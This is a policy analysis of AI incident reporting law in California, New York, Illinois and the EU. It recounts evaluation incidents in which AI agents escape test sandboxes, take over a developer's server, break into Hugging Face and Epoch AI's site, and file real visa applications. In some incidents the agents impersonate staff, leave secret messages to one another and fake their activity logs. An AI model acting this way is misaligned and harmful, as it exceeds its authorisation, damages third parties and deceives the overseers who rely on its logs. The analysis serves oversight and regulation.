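In a separate test, a model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. According to Hoefer, the practice copy failed to load, and the model then found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it there. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and nineteen in August. The department had processed none of them when they came to light. It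 is unclear when Anthropic noticed. If it had caught the application in May, it might have prevented the other nineteen. Anthropic had already begun looking for trouble in its cybersecurity tests when the model filed those.

Anthropic disclosed these events on 9 October, along with cases in which Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server or worked around a fee or access token to reach data. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the real-world impact as minimal and the behaviour as much less severe than the earlier break-ins. The company had notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems and partly because they had asked it not to.

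Leaving out the names protects the victims, but it also makes Anthropic's assessment of the harm hard to check. The Philadelphia case is easier to assess because the police spoke publicly and had looked up the tip in their own records.

### Different remedies for slow detection and slow telling

A legal deadline that starts when a company becomes aware of an incident would have helped in the Medicare case, but it would have made little difference in Anthropic's three July cases, which took up to 114 days to detect and three days to disclose. Such a deadline might even give companies another reason not to look for incidents.

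Faster detection depends on what companies do during and after their tests. Anthropic conceded that it and Irregular could have checked every route to the internet before testing began, watched the logs in real time and reviewed the transcripts more thoroughly. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations after the October cases. This prevents some incidents but makes the tests less realistic. A regulator could require companies to search their stored records periodically, and Anthropic's experience suggests that at least a first search need not take long.

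To report incidents faster, a company has to warn the affected party before completing its own inquiry, and it needs to have someone to warn. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave this kind of early warning after agents in one of its evaluations misused GitHub, a platform for sharing code. AISI notified GitHub before publishing anything, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and alert the users the agents had interacted with. AISI is a public body with no product to sell, so its example is only a partial guide to how a company would behave.

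Publishing exact dates can also hurt a company. Anthropic's dates for July let anyone calculate how long it had missed the problem, but nobody can do this for Meta because its incident has no public date. Hoefer notes that such details can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor. Requiring every company to give all four dates would at least remove the advantage of being vague.

### Two reports on the same day

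In October, Trajectory Labs, a small company that evaluates AI models, gave a group of agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched the live website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, for benchmark answers that were not there. They probed for hidden pages, attempted a common type of database attack and impersonated Epoch staff by name and job title. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy, found the real site's IP address and returned to it. This happened twice, according to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026).

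Both organisations published reports on 13 November, although no regulator required them to. Trajectory described its failures in detail, including a gap in oversight when a manager went on medical leave. In *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, Epoch AI reported that the agents had accessed no private data. It also proposed three minimum standards for companies that run such tests: prior consent from the site's owner, active monitoring during the test and full reporting afterwards.

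Neely attributes this openness to "the certainty that the other party would publish". That certainty would put q at 1 in the worked example. He concedes that two reports are weak evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. A company that sells safety evaluations may lose less by admitting a fault than by hiding one from its clients.

Neely's explanation can be checked against the case of Gemini's three victims. Google says they also knew what had happened, but there is no sign that any of them went public before the Wall Street Journal reported the incidents. A company whose guessable password let a model in has its own reasons to stay quiet, and some of the organisations in Anthropic's October report asked for anonymity. Epoch had little to be embarrassed about, since the agents got nothing private, and publishing research is its business. Telling the victim therefore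 makes publicity more likely mainly when the victim is willing to talk.

### Australia's planned legislation

The Medicare breach led Australia's government to set up a taskforce and order a rapid review by its agencies. According to Information Age, it also strengthened the case for dedicated AI safety legislation, which the government intends to introduce in 2027. OpenAI has offered to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to identify and disclose such incidents. That would give Australia technical advice and OpenAI some influence over rules it would have to follow.

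If OpenAI had been required to notify Australia within 72 hours of becoming aware, counting from 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. That would still have been 57 days after the breach, so a reporting deadline would need to be paired with a duty to monitor.

The government would also have to replace the public inbox with a staffed contact point and get reports from the agency to national cybersecurity officials faster. Deciding which incidents a law should cover is harder. A law limited to serious harm might well have exempted the Medicare breach, because OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read patient records or deleted any data.

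## State reporting laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It already applied to OpenAI when the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, but state officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the break-in. New York and Illinois have adopted the same definition of a reportable incident in laws that take effect on 1 January 2027.

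### Who must report, and how quickly

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) puts the duty to report on any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties, such as publishing a safety framework and following it.

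New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) uses the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). The table draws on SB 53, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

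| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred | 72 hours after having good reason to believe that one has occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same | The same |
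| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | The same as New York |
| Public access to reports | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt | Exempt |
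| First annual summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Hochul had proposed California's 15-day deadline, but New York's legislators insisted on 72 hours and on a duty to report that begins once a company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The events of July show that the deadline can matter. On 5 July, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. If that event had been reportable, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the agents entered Hugging Face. A 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. An early report might not have changed anything, since OpenAI had resumed its tests by 7 July and a state office would have had only days to understand the report and act on it.

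Every frontier developer must report, but the states can fine only large developers for not reporting. The maximum fine for a first offence is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected fine is at most $100,000. The fines therefore add little to L, the developer's loss if it is caught after staying silent. The laws may raise L more by making silence illegal, because customers and courts are likely to judge concealment more harshly when it is unlawful.

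Keeping reports out of public records lowers D, what a company loses by reporting. But none of the three states promises leniency to a company that reports, and in Illinois the report goes to the official who would sue the company.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

All three laws require reports only of a "critical safety incident", which they define in the same way. There are four kinds:

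- Model theft: somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- Catastrophic harm: a "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys more than $1 billion of property. A frontier model must have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.
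- Loss of control: the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

### Testing the Hugging Face break-in against the law

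The model theft category clearly does not apply. The two companies have described the theft of credentials, code and data, but not of a frontier model's weights. Even if the agents had taken weights, the category would not have applied, because nobody was physically hurt.

The agents' conduct fits the catastrophic harm category, but the damage does not. They carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control, and the definition lists both. The financial threshold is $1 billion, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the financial harm as limited. A fall in a company's share price would not count towards the threshold.

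The incident falls outside the loss of control category only because nobody was injured. The statutes do not define "loss of control", but agents that escape a test environment and take over their developer's server seem to fit any ordinary meaning of the phrase.

That leaves deception, the only category that does not require actual harm. In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it arguable that the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents might simply have used every available means to complete their task, and nobody outside the company knew then whether they had tried to hide their actions. In late August, METR published findings that the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This evidence makes the case for deception much stronger.

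The law's exclusion for evaluations covers only deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* described it more broadly, reporting that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill on set tasks, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it was meant to provoke an attack on a real company. The exclusion better fits an April case, also reported by KQED, in which an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model escaped from a sealed environment and sent a message because a researcher had asked it to. Even then, the exclusion might not cover what Mythos did next, which was to find a way to the wider internet.

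The hardest condition to meet is that the deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and it seems defensible to argue either that the incident met it or that it didn't. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in AI raise the potential for harm to some degree, and that a break-in with limited damage falls far short of mass injury. But the legislature named unsupervised cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe, and the agents did both. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local.

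Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". That was a reasonable conclusion from the facts public at the time, about two weeks before METR's report. In September, a Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover "every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company".

The doubt about deception matters because the developer is the first to decide whether an incident qualifies. A developer that preferred silence could have found a respectable legal argument for not reporting. Arnold and Llerena object that officials often need the information a report is supposed to contain before they can tell whether a model was deceptive or whether an incident reveals greater danger.

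The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* states that the summer's other incidents, OpenAI's break-in and the similar ones that Anthropic and Meta disclosed, did not trigger California's AI law either.

### Why the definition is narrow

The definition is narrow partly because lawmakers had to compromise to pass any law. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had earlier written a stronger bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor". Before passing SB 53, lawmakers limited the hacking incidents that companies must report to those that cause physical harm, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line*. New York's original bill covered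 even incidents that only had the potential to cause serious harm and allowed fines of up to $30 million, but the final version adopted California's definition. Wiener told Mission Local he believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face break-in.

There is also a good argument for a narrow reporting duty. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that not every anomaly, near miss or false positive should require a formal report, and that voluntary channels are better for less serious events. Its members would bear the cost of a broader duty, but the volume of possible reports is a real problem. METR has found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests, and Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts and found four break-ins. If every attempt to get around a restriction were reportable, an emergency agency could receive thousands of reports and miss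 the few serious ones. Companies would also spend time on paperwork that they could spend fixing faults.

One compromise is to require companies to report events such as deaths and disruption of critical infrastructure, but let them choose whether to report near misses. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* quotes a supporter of this idea. This would reduce the reporting burden, but near misses are the events companies have least reason to report voluntarily.

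The present laws have the opposite weakness, because three of their four categories apply only after someone has been hurt or after enormous damage. In most such cases the authorities would hear about the harm anyway, as Arnold and Llerena observe, though they might not learn that an AI model had caused it. The duty to report is therefore clearest where q (the chance of discovery) is already high, and mostly absent where a company could easily keep the incident secret.

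Arnold and Llerena would require more reports but make most of them less urgent. A developer could send a brief notice while it dealt with the problem and a fuller account later, or combine less serious incidents in a periodic report. They think laws can cover a wider range of events as long as each report is short. This answers much of the objection that reporting burdens companies, but less of the objection that it overloads agencies, which would still need staff who could recognise an important report. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California must make in carrying out the law.

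### What happens after a report

A report to Cal OES needs to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The company may amend the report later but does not have to. Cal OES must review the report and may pass it to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but SB 53 does not require anyone to investigate.

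Such a report would have left out most of what outsiders wanted to know about the July break-in. Arnold and Llerena list questions about how secure the test environment was, what prompts and incentives OpenAI gave the agents, whether there had been earlier warnings and how quickly the company told those affected. OpenAI answered some of these questions in August, but it chose which ones. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and repaired its failures. They covered the period from 26 June to 13 July according to Mission Local, or one week according to Forlini. Neither period includes the first warnings in May.

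LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require incident reports but do not specify what evidence developers must keep or what investigation should follow. The statutes require large developers to keep unredacted copies of the documents they publish with redactions for five years, but this requirement does not cover the logs of an agent that broke into another company. In August, state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, but they acted under other laws and after the incident had become public.

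Internal use is a less obvious gap because the laws do not exempt it. An incident involving an unreleased model is reportable if the model passes the computing threshold and the incident fits one of the four categories. Large developers must also send the state summaries of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. That wording is weak because it sets no minimum standard for an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that when a duty depends on a risk assessment and the law sets no such standard, a company has a reason to assess less thoroughly or not at all. Developers must publish and follow frameworks that describe how they assess risks from internal use, but they write those frameworks themselves.

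*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations for state and EU rules. The table compares the recommendations with the current laws in the three states.

| GovAI's recommendation | Position under the three state laws |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Only deception is reportable without actual harm |
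| Cover incidents in training, evaluation and internal use | Covered only if the incident fits one of the four categories |
| Require independent investigation of serious incidents and near misses | No such duty |
| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | No such duty |
| Specify what data developers must preserve | No rule on logs or other evidence of an incident |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Reports are confidential, but with no promise of leniency |
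| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Developers describe in advance how they respond to incidents; states publish anonymised summaries |

The ability to trace agents would have helped in July, when Hugging Face could see that an AI agent had attacked it but did not know whose model was responsible. Requiring companies to report near misses would probably do the most to reduce silence, because they currently have no duty to report them. But the value of this requirement would depend on the other changes. If companies did not also have to preserve logs, they could send a few vague sentences that nobody could check.

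The Carnegie report is more favorable to the current design. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence before legislators commit to detailed rules. Companies choose and disclose their own safety practices, and public bodies check what they are told. The idea comes from Bommasani and colleagues, whose report for the governor summed it up as "trust but verify". Carnegie calls the law a "critical first step" but wants California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

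So far the law relies more on what companies report than on checks of whether it is true. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that the law has no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement would depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The July break-in supports that objection, since most of the pressure on OpenAI came from Hugging Face, journalists and anonymous insiders. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has also opened an investigation, according to Mission Local. Illinois will add annual outside audits from 2028, and in August California's legislature passed two bills on outside checks, AB 1405 and SB 813.

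### Employees who know about a failure

Employees make silence riskier for a company because any of them may tell someone outside. Suppose n people know about a failure and each has a probability p of revealing it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

q = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each person who knows about a failure has a 1% chance of disclosing it (p) and 40 people know, the chance that at least one does (q) is about 33%. In the worked example, this is roughly the point at which reporting is no worse for the company than silence. If legal protection raises p to 2%, 20 people are enough. Employees' decisions are not independent, since fear of the same employer may keep all of them quiet and one person's example may encourage the rest. A company can also lower q by telling fewer people about a failure, but it then has fewer people to fix it.

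SB 53 protects a "covered employee", someone whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not use a contract to stop such an employee from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the act. It also may not punish the employee for telling them. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the information.

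If a dispute reaches court, the employee need only show that the disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. A successful employee can recover legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who files a complaint through it, and share the complaints with their directors every quarter.

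These protections are substantial, but they cover only some of the people who might know about a failure. Lawmakers removed contractors from the bill, according to an analysis by California Legislature staff. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late changes of this kind for narrowing eligibility and weakening the safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who discovers a failure by chance, in a job unrelated to safety, is probably not a covered employee. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but it may not help if the company has broken no law.

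The narrow definition of an incident weakens the protection further. If OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in, its silence would not have violated the reporting duty. An employee who told the attorney general about the break-in would have needed another ground for protection, most likely that the break-in revealed a specific danger of catastrophe. That ground is close to the condition that makes the deception category so uncertain, so it is unlikely to reassure an employee deciding whether to risk a career.

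SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists. It would not have covered the people who corrected OpenAI's account of the break-in through Reuters, or the employees who spoke to the press about the German wiki.

Illinois has a whistleblower section similar to California's. It adds the state's emergency management agency to the list of permitted recipients but leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof and legal fees. New York's amended act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general employment law.

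The European Union protects a wider group. Its AI Act extends a 2019 directive on whistleblowers to breaches of the act, and the directive covers contractors, former staff and some job applicants as well as employees. The directive also protects people who go public in certain circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent. In November 2025, the European Commission's AI Office opened a confidential online channel that accepts anonymous reports. An employee in San Francisco could send a tip there, but European law would probably do little to stop an American employer from retaliating.

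Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill, in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect contractors as well as employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security, without California's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. It would have given clearer protection than SB 53 to someone who warned the government about OpenAI's agents in June. The bill does not appear to have become law, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in January 2027.

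### What California has published so far

Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a portal where developers and members of the public can submit incident reports confidentially. The page does not give the number of reports received. The first official figures should come in the anonymised, aggregated summary that Cal OES must produce each year from 1 January 2027.

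California's summary of incidents reported under SB 53 may list none. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said at the hearing that when the law passed, no frontier company had met its thresholds for an incident report. She added that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If the summary lists no incidents, outsiders won't be able to tell whether developers found nothing serious or decided that their incidents did not qualify. If it lists one or two, it might include little detail, because there are so few frontier developers that any detail could identify the company.

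California will find it harder than New York to correct the definition of "critical safety incident". SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, but only to the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. Changing the definition of a critical safety incident would therefore normally take a new statute. New York's office can make rules to carry out its state's law and may consider additional reporting requirements, including for information after a critical safety incident. It could probably use this power to ask for fuller reports, though a company might challenge a rule that made near misses reportable when the statute does not.

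Political support for changing California's law has grown since July. OpenAI, whose leaders opposed SB 1047, has asked the state to strengthen SB 53, including its protections against models that get around internal security controls. In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of SB 1047, which he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards and oversight on 18 November. Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026) reported in December that legislators also want to revisit SB 53, less than a year after it took effect.

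## The European Union's duty to report serious incidents

California did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, but OpenAI reported it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable AI models. The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of harm than the American state laws and allows much larger fines, but lawyers disagree about whether the Act required this report.

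### Two duties, one of them postponed

The act contains two duties to report serious incidents. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models so capable that their failures could do harm on a large scale. As adopted in 2024, the act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold, has systemic risk. Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. OpenAI therefore falls under Article 55, while a company that sells a hiring tool built on an OpenAI model would fall under Article 73.

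| | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
| Who receives reports | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | National market surveillance authorities |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Start | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
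| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher | Set by each member state within the act's limits |

Article 73 was originally due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, states that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities made compliance harder than expected. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives two new dates for high-risk systems, the first for uses such as hiring, education and policing, and the second for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

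Article 73 is more detailed than Article 55. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), a provider's deadline starts once it knows of a potentially serious incident and finds at least a reasonable likelihood that its system caused it. The provider may send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in any way that could affect a later study of the causes. Neither Article 55 nor the American state laws contain a comparable rule on preserving evidence.

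The fines are large enough to affect a company's decision about whether to report. A developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million under Article 55. If the chance of discovery is one in ten, the expected fine is up to €30 million, compared with an expected fine of at most $100,000 for a first offence in California.

### The four harms

Both articles rely on the same definition, which Sidhu and colleagues quote in full. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to any of these:

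- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- an infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

A single death is enough to require a report, whatever the model's part in it, and property damage need not reach $1 billion. But all four categories require actual harm. If a model deceives its developer and no harm results, California might require a report, but the EU definition as worded would not.

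The law firm DLA Piper (2025) writes that the act leaves many of these terms undefined or vague, and that companies have criticised it for this. The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. According to Taylor Wessing, the draft's factors for judging harm to property include how significant the damaged property is and whether the damage is permanent. The guidance covers only high-risk systems, but Article 55 uses the same words.

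### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, turns "without undue delay" into fixed deadlines. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. *Article 55* lets providers rely on such a code to show that they comply with the law until the EU publishes a formal standard. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting rules, and Meta declined to sign.

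| What the model led to, or probably led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

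The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved. The first report gives the dates of the incident, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement and the company's response. It also includes anything the company thinks the authorities should do. The company sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. A final report is due within 60 days after that.

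By then the company must also have analysed the root cause. The analysis covers the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The company also reports related patterns from its monitoring, which may include data on near misses. It keeps its records for at least five years. These terms require much more than California's "short and plain statement". They would seem to cover, for example, the unpublished prompt that OpenAI gave its agents in July.

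Signatories also promise to look for incidents by checking news and police reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and other companies to report problems. This partly addresses the temptation not to look. However, most of the incidents of 2026 left traces in the companies' own test logs, and the press didn't know about them.

The five-day category matters most for those incidents, because the act's list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches. If the agents' takeover of an internal OpenAI server, found on 5 July, was a serious breach, the first report was due by 10 July, a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. For the Medicare breach, the same deadline would have passed by 17 August, 24 days before OpenAI wrote to the Australian government. It is uncertain whether the EU's rules cover an incident in Australia. Even if they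 do, Article 55 and the code's deadlines require a company to tell only the authorities, not the victim.

### Companies that did not sign

Article 55 equally binds Meta and other companies that did not sign the code, but it sets no deadline in days. They must track, document and report serious incidents without undue delay, and show the Commission that they have adequate means of doing so. A company that takes three weeks to report could argue that it needed the time to establish what had happened, which was the reason OpenAI gave for its delay in the Medicare case.

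Companies have some reasons to sign the code. The Commission warns in its guidelines that those that don't sign may receive more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less about how they work. The act also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

The Commission has published a template for reports under Article 55 and says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That may slightly lower D, the cost of disclosure. It does not create a safe harbour, because the Commission has not promised to reduce fines for companies that report promptly or to keep their reports out of enforcement cases.

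### The AI Office's first case

A Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. If that is right, OpenAI contacted the Commission by 21 July. It would have met the five-day deadline for reporting the Hugging Face break-in even if it realised its role on 16 July, the earliest reported date.

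At that point the Commission could do little with the information. The duties had applied for almost a year, but the powers to investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines began only on 2 August, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission first used these powers later that month, when it demanded information from major developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, its executive vice-president for technology, did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

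By October the Commission was asking more specific questions. The German news agency dpa-AFX reported on 9 October, in *KI-Angriffe* (2026), that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after the cyberattacks by their systems. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office had judged the documents both companies volunteered to be insufficient. Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how model use is monitored. One security question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

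The Commission has not published its assessment, so its later questions are the best evidence of what it thought was missing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that the Commission asked both companies for more detail in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. A careful account of one break-in would not answer most of these questions. By November both companies had disclosed further incidents, which gave the Commission good reason to ask for a full count.

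The Commission had not formally opened an investigation by 6 December, though news reports often use that word, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) did in October. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. The requests have legal force of their own, because the act allows the Commission to fine a company that refuses to answer or gives misleading information.

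Bloomberg's sources also indicated that the Commission might allege that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. That breach is separate from late or incomplete reporting, so a company that reports promptly can still face a fine of up to 3% of turnover for the events in its report.

In another case, OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident known as "RubyGems", apparently named after a registry of software packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. In its headline, Euractiv presents the missing report as a failure to follow EU rules, but it concedes in the article that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be. OpenAI may have judged that this one was not severe enough to report.

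OpenAI and Anthropic went to the Commission early, and press reports name both as facing formal cases. Those reports do not name Google or Meta, whose models also broke into other companies' systems. Other companies could see this as a reason not to report early. The comparison is limited, because Anthropic had more incidents than Meta is known to have had, OpenAI's agents did more damage, and the Commission may have questioned Google and Meta without saying so. Still, a regulator that wants companies to volunteer information should explain how reporting early helped those that did.

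### Whether OpenAI had to report

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the Hugging Face break-in to be reported. Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably does not cover it. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, also doubts that the act required the report.

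Two of the four harms are easy to rule out. Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health. It is less clear whether a platform that many developers depend on counts as critical infrastructure, but the disruption would have to be irreversible, and neither company has published anything suggesting that it was.

The incident might count as serious harm to property, but this is doubtful. The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers and copied private repositories. Cleaning up after such an attack costs money, and the copying cannot be undone. But the servers still worked, and Arnold and Llerena describe the financial harm as limited. If the AI Office took the approach in the draft guidance on Article 73, the lack of known permanent damage would count against placing the incident in this category.

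The argument from fundamental rights is stronger, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and some of the internal datasets and credentials that the agents reached may have identified people in Europe. But the definition requires an infringement of legal obligations, and being hacked is not automatically one. Someone would have to show that OpenAI or Hugging Face had broken a duty under data protection law, and the companies have not published enough about the data for outsiders to judge.

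Fischer and Presta note that the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, which would plainly include this one, but that the guidelines are not legally binding. A court could decide that the Commission had added a fifth harm to a list of four. The guidelines probably matter more in practice than their legal status suggests, since the Commission also decides whether to seek a fine. OpenAI had also signed a code with a five-day deadline for reporting such breaches, so reporting was clearly the safer course.

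A more basic objection is that the act may not apply to tests at all. It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exclusion appears both in the act's scope and in its definition of a general-purpose model, according to *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Legal experts raised this point in October, because the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests.

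The exclusion may apply differently to the two models that OpenAI was testing. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have been on the market already, so the exclusion fits it poorly, although OpenAI had reduced its safeguards for the test. The other model was a research prototype that OpenAI said it had never meant to release, which is close to what the exclusion describes. The exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the act defines this as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had intended its agents to stay inside one.

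The act's preamble, however, supports the Commission's position. Under *Recital 115*, a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". The code likewise covers a model's entire life cycle. The recital doesn't settle the question, because a recital can guide a court but cannot create a duty.

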